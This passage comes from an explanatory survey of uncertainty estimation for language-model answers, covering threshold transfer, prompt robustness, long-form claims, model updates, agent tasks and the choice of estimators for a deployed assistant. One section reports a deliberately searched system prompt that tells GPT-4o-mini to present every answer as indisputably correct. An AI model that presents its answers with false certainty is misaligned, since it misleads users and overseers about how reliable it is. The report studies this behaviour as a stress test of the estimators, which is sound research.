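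Only MARS, semantic entropy and two versions of eccentricity had an ARE below 0.10 in all ten tests. But a low ARE isn't enough to recommend an estimator, since a threshold set on random scores would carry over perfectly. The attention score, which summarizes the model's internal attention patterns, has the lowest ARE for Llama on TriviaQA, at 0.027, but its average AUROC on the same dataset is only 0.56 in *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026), a study of 11 models.

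A limit on the error rate among accepted answers is harder to carry over than a recall target, because that error rate also depends on the model's accuracy. For example, if a threshold accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and the model answers 80% of questions correctly, about 6% of the accepted answers are wrong. If the model answers only 40% correctly, the threshold still rejects 80% of wrong answers, but about 27% of the accepted answers are wrong.

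*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) tested thresholds that must keep the error rate below 10% with 95% confidence. A threshold set on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, let one model answer 28.8% of the questions in ARC, another multiple-choice benchmark, while a threshold set on ARC itself let it answer 69.5%. The MMLU threshold let the Qwen and Gemma models answer none of them.

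A few new labels don't solve this. Even if all 25 labelled answers are correct, the upper bound on the error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/25), or 11.3%. Getting below 10% takes 29 accepted answers with no errors, and the paper found that fewer than 50 examples were not enough in practice.

With a threshold from Natural Questions, the models could answer no TriviaQA questions, however many TriviaQA labels were available. The paper attributes this to incompatible datasets. Another possible reason is that the scores could not isolate any group of TriviaQA answers with few enough errors, which would be a failure of the scores rather than of the transfer. Bakman and colleagues found low AREs between the same two datasets, which fits this second explanation.

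*Shared Doubt* (2026) tested a classifier that takes a model's activations as input, using languages absent from the classifier's training. Here too, calibration carried over best when the model's accuracy was similar in the training language and the new one.

### Typos, earlier chat and confident prompts

Bakman and colleagues also changed the prompt without changing the question's correct answer. They inserted one or two typos, or put three questions and answers from the same dataset or a different one before the question. They then measured the prediction rejection ratio (PRR) for each estimator.

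Most estimators still worked well when questions contained typos or came in the middle of a conversation. Earlier chat clearly hurt only the attention score, and on GSM8K with GPT-4o-mini, similar earlier questions improved the token-probability scores. A user probably doesn't need to select a new estimator because of these changes alone.

Prompts that urged the model to sound sure worsened the estimators' performance more. The researchers instructed Llama to be confident and avoid hesitation, which a company might plausibly do in its own system prompt. For GPT-4o-mini, they searched for a harmful prompt by revising the instruction over 15 rounds, measuring three estimators on 150 questions, and keeping the version that worsened their performance most. That version instructed the model to present every answer as indisputably correct, whether or not it was accurate.

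PRR fell across the datasets, especially for the token-probability scores on GPT-4o-mini. It fell less for consistency scores, even though two of the three estimators that guided the search were consistency scores. The GPT-4o-mini result comes from a deliberate attack, so it probably overstates the effect of an ordinary change in tone.

A combination that relies heavily on token probabilities could also perform worse, while one that includes consistency might decline less. Bakman and colleagues tested their combinations only with ordinary prompts, so their results don't show whether this happens.

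### From short answers to long ones

An estimator chosen on short answers can't score a biography directly, because some claims in the biography may be true and others false. Bakman and colleagues split long answers into claims and tried three ways of scoring each one. The simplest treats the claim as the answer to the original request. The second has the model write a question that the claim answers, then scores the claim as the answer to that question. The third also has the model answer the new question from scratch.

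For the claim "Jefferson was born in 1743", the model might write the question "When was Jefferson born?" and answer it. If the new answer is also 1743, the estimator scores it. If the new answer is a different year, the claim gets the highest possible uncertainty.

The third method worked best and the simplest worst on 50 requests for biographies and 50 on other subjects. Writing five questions per claim and averaging the scores helped further. The method also avoids Vashurin and colleagues' objection that a second sample of a biography may not mention the same claim.

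However, it requires far more computation. With a consistency score based on five samples, each question takes about seven calls: one to write it, one to answer it and five for the samples. Asking five questions per claim takes 35 calls, so a text with 30 claims needs more than 1,000. PRR was still noticeably lower than on short questions, so a good result on TriviaQA is weak evidence that an estimator will work on long texts.

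### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

AUROC and calibration don't show whether a confidence score depends on the answer at all. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues simulate a score that depends only on how difficult each question is. It has an AUROC of 0.83 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.01, but it gives the answers "Jefferson" and "Monroe" the same confidence. They therefore propose three more measures, none of which needs correctness labels.

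**Robustness** measures how stable the score is when the instruction is reworded but the answer stays the same. The researchers tried ten wordings, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". They took the standard deviation of the scores for answers with the same meaning and subtracted its average from 1. In one example, Qwen-14B is asked at which electrode oxidation occurs and answers "the anode" under all ten wordings. Its verbalized confidence is 0.95 every time, but P(True) is 1.00 under five wordings and 0.00 under the other five, so P(True) has a robustness of 0.5.

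**Stability** is the same calculation applied to differently worded answers under one prompt. When asked which lens is thicker at the edges than in the middle, Llama-70B answered "Concave lens" in some samples and "Concave" in others. SAPLMA, the classifier on activations, gave "Concave lens" a confidence of 0.07 and "Concave" a confidence of 1.00. It uses only the activations at the last token, so an extra word at the end can change the score completely.

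**Sensitivity** measures whether the score changes when the answer's meaning changes. The researchers sampled ten answers, had GPT-4o group them by meaning, and compared the largest group with the smallest:

sensitivity = average of |gap between the two groups − gap within the largest group|

A gap here is the average difference in confidence between pairs of answers. In the lens example, some samples gave the wrong answer "Convex". P(IK) uses only the question, so it gave every answer a confidence of 0.90 and has a sensitivity of 0. Verbalized confidence was 1.00 for "Convex" and 0.00 for both correct answers. Its sensitivity is therefore 1, the maximum, even though these confidence values are the reverse of what they should be.

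The table averages the published results over the four datasets, each with 1,000 test questions. Higher is better except for ECE.

| Estimator | AUROC | ECE | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| P(True) | 0.74 | 0.28 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.23 |
| SAPLMA | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.18 |
| P(IK) | 0.70 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
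| Verbalized confidence | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Attention score | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

None of the ten estimators in the study was best on every measure. A score that barely varies, such as the attention score, can easily have high robustness and stability, but random variation can raise sensitivity. In the simulation, a score that randomly returned 0 or 1 had a sensitivity of 0.18, the same as sequence probability in the table, but a stability of only 0.72. The measures are therefore useful only when considered together and alongside AUROC.

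Some evidence suggests that sensitivity reflects more than noise. P(True)'s sensitivity averaged 0.35 when one group of answers was correct and the other wrong, and 0.23 when both were correct or both wrong. This is a good reason to prefer P(True) to P(IK) for applications that must choose among several candidate answers, even though P(IK) is better calibrated.

The ten wordings changed only the instruction to answer, not the request to state confidence. When the researchers reworded that request instead, for example by asking for a number from 0 to 10 or a phrase such as "highly likely", the robustness of verbalized confidence fell from 0.986 to 0.913. The study leaves out consistency scores because its own measures compare repeated answers, so it can't show whether the best sampling-based estimators do better.

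### Unfamiliar questions

Wang, Moktar and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs*, tested 12 estimators on Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model, using both familiar tasks and questions about things it could not have seen in training. The familiar tasks were CoQA and bAbIQA, which provide a text to read. The other questions came from ALCUNA and were about invented entities, for example the latitude at which a made-up organism lives.

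The first three columns show the PRR with human grades, and the last shows it with grades from Gemma, another language model. Mahalanobis distance is a density-based estimator.

| Estimator | CoQA, human | bAbIQA, human | ALCUNA, human | ALCUNA, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.168 | 0.424 | 0.711 | −0.131 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.180 | 0.534 | 0.647 | 0.313 |
| Sequence probability | 0.155 | 0.575 | 0.512 | −0.368 |
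| Mahalanobis distance | −0.012 | 0.317 | 0.334 | 0.414 |
| P(True) | −0.026 | −0.375 | 0.334 | −0.032 |

Someone who chose an estimator by its results on bAbIQA would pick sequence probability, which ranks eighth of the 12 estimators on ALCUNA and trails the best by 0.20. Someone who used CoQA would pick semantic entropy, which does much better on ALCUNA and is among the top four on all three datasets under human grading.

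The paper recommends density-based estimators and P(True) for unfamiliar questions, but its human grades don't support this. Under human grading, P(True) improves on ALCUNA but still ties with Mahalanobis distance for the second-lowest PRR. Mahalanobis distance ranks first only when Gemma or Vicuna, another language model, grades the answers. So the choice of grader affects which method ranks first on ALCUNA more than the move to unfamiliar questions does.

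ALCUNA also differs in its scoring. The prompt lets the model answer "I don't know", and the researchers give that reply the best grade. An estimator must therefore give high confidence to an admission of ignorance, which isn't the usual task. The study is good evidence that rankings can change, but it uses only one old model and one unfamiliar dataset, so it is a poor guide to which estimator to use.

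### After a model update

A new version of a model may know the answers to questions that the old version got wrong. In *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge*, Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) tested confidence estimation on versions of three open models (Marin 8B and two sizes of Olmo 3) saved during training. They trained confidence estimators on early versions and used them on later ones. They also tested self-consistency, which needs no training.

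An estimator can look good after such an update simply because most answers don't change. Common facts stay right and obscure ones stay wrong. The researchers therefore also measured AUROC on a contrast set, which contains only questions that one version answers correctly and another doesn't. Since exactly one of the two answers is right, they adjust the confidences p₁ and p₂ accordingly:

adjusted p₁ = p₁(1 − p₂) / [p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)]

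Confidences of 0.8 and 0.6, for instance, become 0.73 and 0.27.

For Marin 8B on Jeopardy questions, self-consistency had an AUROC of 0.886 on the full set, close to the 0.890 of an estimator trained on the later versions. On the contrast set, it reached only 0.760, compared with 0.825 for the trained estimator. Even 0.760 may overstate how well self-consistency works, because later versions are usually right more often. On TriviaQA, a baseline that always favored the later version of Marin reached 0.783 without using the question.

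Estimators trained on earlier versions also underperformed on the contrast sets. Training on several versions at once helped, and a user who has labelled answers from more than one version could try this. A test on the full set may be enough for someone who only wants to reject doubtful answers, but it can miss failures on the questions for which the update mattered.

When an application may run any of several known model configurations, another option is to use one cautious threshold for all of them. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (2026) examines this approach for conformal prediction, which returns a set of possible answers that should contain the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The method sets a threshold for each configuration and then uses the largest, which admits the most answers. This preserves the 90% guarantee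 for every configuration, as long as new questions resemble the labelled ones used to set the thresholds. The sets may be larger than necessary, and the guarantee doesn't cover untested configurations.

None of these experiments tests a commercial model before and after an update. The saved versions come from pretraining, before a model is trained as an assistant, so verbalized confidence without extra training was too poor to include. The experiments also don't show whether the best estimator before an update is still the best afterwards, or whether a trained combination keeps its advantage.

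### Multi-step agent tasks

An agent may look up a booking, ask the customer a question, cancel the booking and issue a refund. The relevant uncertainty is whether the whole sequence succeeds, but most existing methods score a single answer, as *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) points out. If a task requires ten steps and each independently succeeds 95% of the time, the task succeeds about 60% of the time.

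Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, adapted ordinary estimators to such tasks and tested them on five models and four sets of tool-use tasks. They computed token probabilities for each action and combined them across the sequence. To measure consistency, they ran the agent three more times and compared the runs. One consistency score measures the overlap between the types of action used, so if one run uses three types and another uses only two of those three, the overlap is 2/3. For another score, a separate model judged whether two runs reached the same outcome. For self-evaluation, the agent's model assessed the record of its own run.

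Consistency methods often performed best, and self-evaluation was the best low-compute option in most settings, but no family of methods was reliable in every setting. The results for token probabilities depended heavily on how the researchers combined probabilities across steps. On telecom tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the probability of the first action had an AUROC of 0.61, while the average over all actions had 0.38, which is worse than chance. With Qwen3.5-9B, the first action had 0.23 and the average had 0.73.

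Such extreme values are uncertain because each task set contains only 50 to 200 tasks. The 95% intervals typically extend about 0.10 on either side, even where successes and failures are both reasonably common. Bouchard and Chauhan therefore treat the rankings within each setting as descriptive. A user would need many more labelled runs to select an estimator reliably, and each run takes much longer to produce and check than a short answer.

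*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) includes experiments with four models and up to 50 steps, but cautions that they don't show how an estimator behaves in large deployments with many tools. These agent studies also don't show whether a combination trained on short answers would work on agent tasks, or whether one trained on one set of agent tasks would work on another.

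## Choosing an estimator for a deployed system

Benchmarks can give a company a shortlist of estimators, but it should make the final choice by testing them on its own questions, because rankings and thresholds change with the model, the task and the prompt. Suppose a company's assistant answers 10,000 customer questions a day, 80% of them correctly. Employees can check answers before customers see them, and the estimator's scores determine which ones they check.

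### The decision and its costs

Take the costs from the earlier example, $1 for a check and $10 for a wrong answer that reaches a customer, so that a check pays when confidence is below 0.9. In general, if a missed error costs m more than catching it would have ($9 here) and a needless check costs f ($1 here), the cutoff is

m / (m + f)

The same formula works for an assistant that refuses to answer instead of asking a person. In that case, f is the value of the correct answer that the customer doesn't get.

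Some companies set a limit on errors instead of putting a price on them. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas et al., 2026) gives a formula for the largest share of questions a system can answer under such a limit. If a model answers a share a of the questions correctly, and at most a share e of the accepted answers may be wrong, a perfect estimator accepts answers to a/(1 − e) of the questions. With 80% accuracy and a limit of 5%, that is 84%. A company that wants to answer 95% of its questions within this limit needs a more accurate model, because a better estimator can't raise the share above 84%.

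Seifi and colleagues tested 12 open models that answer questions about images. With errors limited to 20%, coverage (the share of questions answered) ranged from 17% to 46% across estimators and from 20% to 61% across models. Changing the model can therefore raise coverage more than changing the estimator.

### Signals, cost limit and shortlist

The next step is to list the signals the provider exposes. Every provider returns text, so the company can always use verbalized confidence, repeated samples or a second model's opinion. Token probabilities may be limited or unavailable. Moslonka and Garnier (2025), in *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate*, note that providers typically expose probabilities for only a few of the likeliest tokens at each step. These are usually enough to compute sequence probability and P(True), but the company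 can only approximate the entropy over all possible tokens. Bouchard and colleagues add that the software between an application and its provider may not pass the probabilities on, so the company should check both the provider and that software.

A token-probability score can also need an extra call. Many applications generate answers at a low temperature, which makes the model pick its most likely token almost every time. In tests by Seifi and colleagues, the low temperature also pushed token entropy close to zero for both right and wrong answers. On short answers, the highest token entropy had an AUROC of 0.62 at a temperature of 0.1. When the researchers generated each answer again at a temperature of 1, just to measure its entropy, the AUROC rose to 0.75.

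The company should set a limit on extra calls and waiting time before it compares methods, since the limit may rule out half of them. Some ways of reducing calls or waiting time lose little accuracy. Hobelsberger and colleagues compared getting five answers with stated confidences from five separate calls with getting them all from one call. The AUROCs differed by 0.03 on average, and each approach was better on two of the four datasets.

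*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) suggests which estimators to try first, depending on which model outputs are available. Its suggestions are based on small open models. If only text is available, it suggests judging short answers with estimators that look for contradictions among samples, such as versions of eccentricity. These estimators did less well at detecting answers that depart from a supplied text. If token probabilities are available, it recommends plain sequence probability as a baseline. Hobelsberger and colleagues also prefer sequence probability when only the ranking matters, and CoCoA when the application needs calibrated confidence, but they tested only one model, with 3 billion parameters. Both sets of recommendations can help narrow down which estimators to test, but they don't replace testing.

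### No labels, 100 labels, several hundred

With **no labelled answers**, the company can't measure which estimator works best on its questions. It can use the one that did best on the most similar benchmark, such as sampled VPD for short answers when only text is available. It can also average two or three normalized scores of different types. For this case, the toolkit by Bouchard and colleagues defaults to a weighted average that follows the BSDetector design, but in Wang and Zhang's tests BSDetector was no better on average than SelfCheckGPT alone.

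The company can also compare the estimators' scores with each other, which requires no labels. If two estimators rank a thousand recent answers almost identically, there is little reason to run both. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* recommends this check before paying for the more expensive methods.

In *Uncertainty Profiles for LLMs*, Guo, Tsai and Lin (2025) chose estimators without correctness labels. They had a model reword a question, clarify it, answer it and review its answer. Differences between these steps measure four sources of uncertainty: sensitivity to wording, ambiguity, missing knowledge and mistakes during generation. The method then picks the estimator whose scores depend most on the task's main sources of uncertainty.

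One method for ordering eight estimators averaged 0.966 over four datasets, on a measure where the ideal order scores 1. A random order averaged 0.931 and the worst order 0.831. The improvement is consistent, but the method wasn't compared with the most obvious alternative, using the estimator with the best average everywhere. Until someone tests that, the method isn't a strong reason to depart from the benchmarks.

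A company without labels can set the threshold according to how many answers its employees have time to check. If they can check 1,000 a day, the application sends them the 1,000 least confident answers. These checks produce the first labels, but only for doubtful answers. Employees should also check a random sample of the answers that the application accepts, so that the company can estimate how many confident answers are wrong.

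Labeling a random sample of about 100 recent answers would reveal roughly 20 errors in this example. An AUROC of 0.80 would then have a 95% interval of about ±0.1. That is precise enough to reject an estimator that performs near chance, but not to rank the good ones, which can take hundreds or thousands of labels. A sensible approach is to pick two or three candidates in advance, drop any that clearly fail, and use either the remaining one that needs the least compute or a plain average of the remaining candidates' scores.

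The threshold will be just as rough. If it flags 18 of the 20 errors, the true share it catches could be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

With several hundred labels, the company can train a logistic regression on a few scores of different types and compare it with the best single estimator. For a fair comparison, it should also calibrate the single estimator and choose every weight and threshold on answers it doesn't use for testing. Cross-validation keeps the test answers separate without setting many labels aside.

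The table shows invented results for 300 answers, 60 of which are wrong. The single estimator is a token-probability score from the original answer, and the combination also uses ten extra samples.

| Rule | Wrong answers missed | Answers checked | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 60 | 0 | $600 |
| Check everything | 0 | 300 | $300 |
| Token probability | 12 | 128 | $248 |
| Trained combination | 9 | 121 | $211 |

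Comparing costs this way is more useful than comparing AUROCs, because AUROC averages over thresholds that the company will never use. It also shows whether an estimator is worth using. In this example, token probability saves only $52 compared with checking everything.

The combination saves another $37 on the 300 answers, which scales to $1,233 a day for 10,000 questions. It also needs 100,000 extra generations a day, so it saves money overall only if each one costs less than about 1.2 cents. The $1,233 is uncertain, because one more error caught or missed among the 300 answers would change it by $300, and an advantage of three errors may be luck.

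### After launch

A threshold needs to be tested separately on each task. Hobelsberger and colleagues accepted answers with a CoCoA confidence above 0.8 on every dataset. This kept 72% of the answers on SQuAD, of which 96% were correct, but only 33% on BoolQ, of which 91% were correct. A company that moved the threshold from a task like SQuAD to one like BoolQ could have to check more than twice as many answers as it had planned. Thresholds can fail even more badly when the questions change.

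The company can track the share of flagged answers every day without labels. A sudden jump suggests that the questions or the model have changed. The random checks of accepted answers still need to continue, because the model could be making more confident errors even if the share of flagged answers stays steady. These checks give slow feedback. If employees find five errors in 100 accepted answers, the true error rate could be between 2% and 11%, so the company should collect several such samples before moving the threshold.

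A new model version, prompt or temperature is a reason to repeat the comparison, because the old verdicts don't apply to the new answers. The company should therefore save the questions and reference answers as well as the verdicts, so that it can grade the new answers quickly.

### Running the expensive estimator only when needed

Ten extra samples for each of 10,000 questions make 100,000 extra generations. If a cheap score settles 70% of the questions first, only 3,000 questions need samples, and the number falls to 30,000. For N questions, a cheap score that takes c₁ extra calls, an expensive one that takes c₂, and a share s settled by the cheap score, the total is

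extra calls = N · [c₁ + (1 − s) · c₂]

Using token probabilities from the original answer takes no extra calls. If P(True) is the first-stage score, c₁ is 1 and the total is 40,000 calls, although judging an answer usually takes less compute than writing one. The first stage saves calls whenever c₁ is less than s · c₂.

This design assumes the cheap score is right about the questions it settles. Suppose the system accepts 6,000 answers based on that score, and 2% of them are wrong. Then 120 errors reach customers, and the expensive estimator can't catch any of them because it never runs on those questions. If it would have caught half, running it on all 6,000 would save 60 × $9 = $540, minus the cost of any needless checks. That would take 60,000 generations, so it pays only if a generation costs less than 0.9 cents.

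The second estimator also has to work on the 3,000 remaining questions. Its AUROC over all questions doesn't show whether it does, because the answers that the first score could not classify may be hard for other estimators too. The company should measure the second estimator's performance on these answers alone.

The saving also depends on the mix of questions. If the questions become harder and the low-compute score is enough to settle only 40% of them, the number of generations doubles to 60,000.

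*Verify when Uncertain* (2025) describes a staged design with two models. The first model answers the question several times. If its answers agree closely, the algorithm accepts them, and if they disagree strongly, it reports an error. The second model answers the question only when agreement falls in between, and the algorithm then measures how well the two models' answers agree.

Checking self-consistency first and sending only inconsistent answers to a second model saves the most calls to that model. However, it accepts self-consistent errors, and Tan and colleagues' results suggest that a second model is most useful for those errors. Also sending the second model a small random share of the consistent answers would at least show how common such errors are.

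### Choosing an estimator for each question

A staged design determines how many estimators to run, whereas per-query selection means choosing which one to trust for each query. This choice is an instance of what the computer scientist John Rice called the algorithm selection problem in 1976. Rice's framework has four parts: the problems to solve, the available algorithms, a measure of how well each algorithm does on each problem, and features of a problem that are known before the choice. A selector is a rule that uses the features to pick an algorithm. Here, the problems are questions with their answers, and the algorithms are estimators.

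AUROC can't serve as the performance measure because it isn't defined for a single answer. The cost of the resulting decision can, and so can the simpler question of whether the estimator rightly accepted or flagged the answer. The most that a selector can gain is then

maximum gain = average result of the best estimator for each question − average result of the best fixed estimator

Suppose estimators X and Y each lead to the right decision for 80% of answers, and their mistakes are independent. At least one of them is right for 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 96% of answers, so a selector that picks one estimator for each answer can gain at most 16 percentage points. But if nothing about a question indicates which estimator is right, the selector is still right for only 80% of answers.

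Now suppose half the questions are factual and half are arithmetic. X is right for 90% of factual questions and 70% of arithmetic ones, and Y is the reverse. Either one alone is still right 80% of the time, but a selector that recognizes the type of question reaches 90%. The upper limit is 97%, so using question type alone gains 10 of the 17 available percentage points.

A useful feature therefore has to predict how the estimators' performance will differ, not just how hard the question is, because all of them may do worse on hard questions. Likely candidates are the length and format of the answer, whether the question is ambiguous, and whether it calls for a fact or a calculation. The features also have to take little computation to obtain. If a selector must run every estimator before choosing one, it saves no computation, and the company might as well use a trained combination of all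 the scores.

### Existing selectors

Seifi and colleagues built a router that chooses an estimator by the length of the answer. It uses the highest token entropy from a second pass at a temperature of 1 for answers of up to five words, and P(True) for longer ones. The researchers used labelled answers to convert each score into an error probability and to set a separate threshold for each length range.

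They also tested an optional third signal, in which a separate prompt lets the model reply "UNKNOWN". If the model gives that reply, the router flags the answer regardless of the other score. The table gives averages over 12 models and six sets of questions. Coverage is the share of questions answered when at most 20% of the accepted answers may be wrong.

| Method | Passes per question | AUROC | Coverage |
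|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy everywhere | 2 | 0.67 | 0.36 |
| P(True) everywhere | 2 | 0.71 | 0.45 |
| Kernel language entropy everywhere | 11 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| Router | 2 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Router with "UNKNOWN" signal | 3 | 0.79 | 0.48 |

The router beats both of its components and matches the AUROC of the best fixed estimator with less than a fifth of the passes. Selection alone therefore mostly saves computation. The increase to 0.79 comes from adding another signal, which is a form of combination. The added signal doesn't raise coverage, probably because it moves doubtful answers further down the ranking without improving the order among the most trusted ones.

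Seifi and colleagues derived their routing rule from the same benchmark results they used to score it, so it may do less well on new questions. Answer length also largely indicates which benchmark a question came from, so the rule may be closer to choosing an estimator for each setting than to judging each question. The rule needs token probabilities, and its length limits may not suit text-only questions because the models all answered questions about images.

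*Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Liu and Zhu, 2026) introduces MetaUE, which estimates uncertainty from the question alone. MetaUE passes the question through an existing text encoder and trains a small network on the output to predict the score of another estimator, Logit Magnitude, which measures the size of the raw numbers a model computes before it converts them into token probabilities. This training requires no labelled answers.

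On questions about news articles with Qwen3.5-4B, MetaUE had an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.750 for Logit Magnitude and 0.766 for a consistency score based on several answers. An application could use MetaUE to send questions with high predicted uncertainty to a stronger model before the weaker one generates an answer. But MetaUE only predicts one estimator's uncertainty score, and doesn't identify which estimator would be most accurate for that answer.

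Other systems select among models. Dey, Merugu and Kaveri (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Fusion*, start with six language models and test them on a tenth of the data. They keep the models with the highest product of accuracy and AUROC. For each new question, all the remaining models answer, and the system returns the answer with the highest value of

accuracy of the model · (1 − uncertainty of the answer)

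If one model has an accuracy of 0.6 and an uncertainty of 0.5, its answer gets a score of 0.30. If a second model has an accuracy of 0.5 and an uncertainty of 0.2, its answer gets 0.40, so the system returns the second model's answer.

The system selects among models using uncertainties from a single estimator, and the best estimator depended on the dataset. On TruthfulQA, the system answered 60.8% of questions correctly with HaloScope, which uses a model's internal representations, and 56.5% with perplexity. On TriviaQA, perplexity did better, at 76.0%, compared with 71.5% for HaloScope. Someone deploying the system therefore still has to choose an estimator, and each added model requires more computation.

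Trinh, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Metacognitive Sensitivity for Test-Time Dynamic Model Selection*, used a bandit, an algorithm that learns from the results of its earlier choices, to choose between two classifiers for each image. The bandit's inputs were each classifier's confidence on that image and a measure of how well its confidence had recently separated right from wrong answers. After 1,000 images, accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points higher than that of the better classifier in each pair. For pairs of more accurate models that match images to text, the gain after 4,000 images was at most 1.0 point.

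The bandit receives the true label after every choice, but a company with a deployed assistant learns whether an answer was correct only if someone checks it. If the company has stored every estimator's score for that answer, it can then see how each one did, so it can train an ordinary classifier instead of using a bandit.

A company could train a small network like MetaUE's to choose between two of its own estimators by predicting which will make the right decision. Answers on which both estimators are right, or both are wrong, don't help the network learn to choose. If each estimator is right 80% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they differ on 32% of answers, so only about 96 of 300 labels are useful. If their mistakes are correlated, even fewer are. A trained combination of the two estimators can learn from all 300 labels.

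### The case for one estimator and the case for several

None of these systems comes with results from a live product, so neither side has evidence from production. Even the paper on the toolkit by Bouchard and colleagues contains no deployment results. The benchmark studies leave out much of what matters in operation, such as latency, outages and maintenance.

A single estimator is cheaper to run and easier to explain. An employee who asks why the assistant flagged an answer can learn that three of five samples disagreed, whereas a weighted sum of ten scores offers no simple reason. A single estimator also needs less maintenance. A combination can break if the provider stops returning token probabilities, if a new model version shifts one of its inputs, or if someone replaces the auxiliary model that compares samples. The company must retrain the combination after each of these changes,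 and it needs a fallback for questions on which one score is missing. If one estimator already meets the company's error limit, a better ranking may not be worth the extra work.

Trained combinations of estimators usually ranked answers slightly better than the best single estimator in each setting. Combining also protects against a bad choice, since a company can't be sure of picking the best estimator. The extra computation can be small when the scores share the same samples. The toolkit by Bouchard and colleagues can score existing answers, so a company can test additional scores on stored samples before changing the live system.

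The cost of an error also affects the choice. In the invented comparison, the combination missed three fewer errors per 300 answers and needed seven fewer checks. If a wrong answer cost $100 instead of $10 and the thresholds stayed the same, the daily saving would grow from $1,233 to $10,233, and the combination would save money overall as long as a generation cost less than about 10 cents. But checking all 300 answers would then cost only $300, less than using either estimator, compared with $1,021 for the combination. The company would have to set much lower tolerances for error and compare both methods again.
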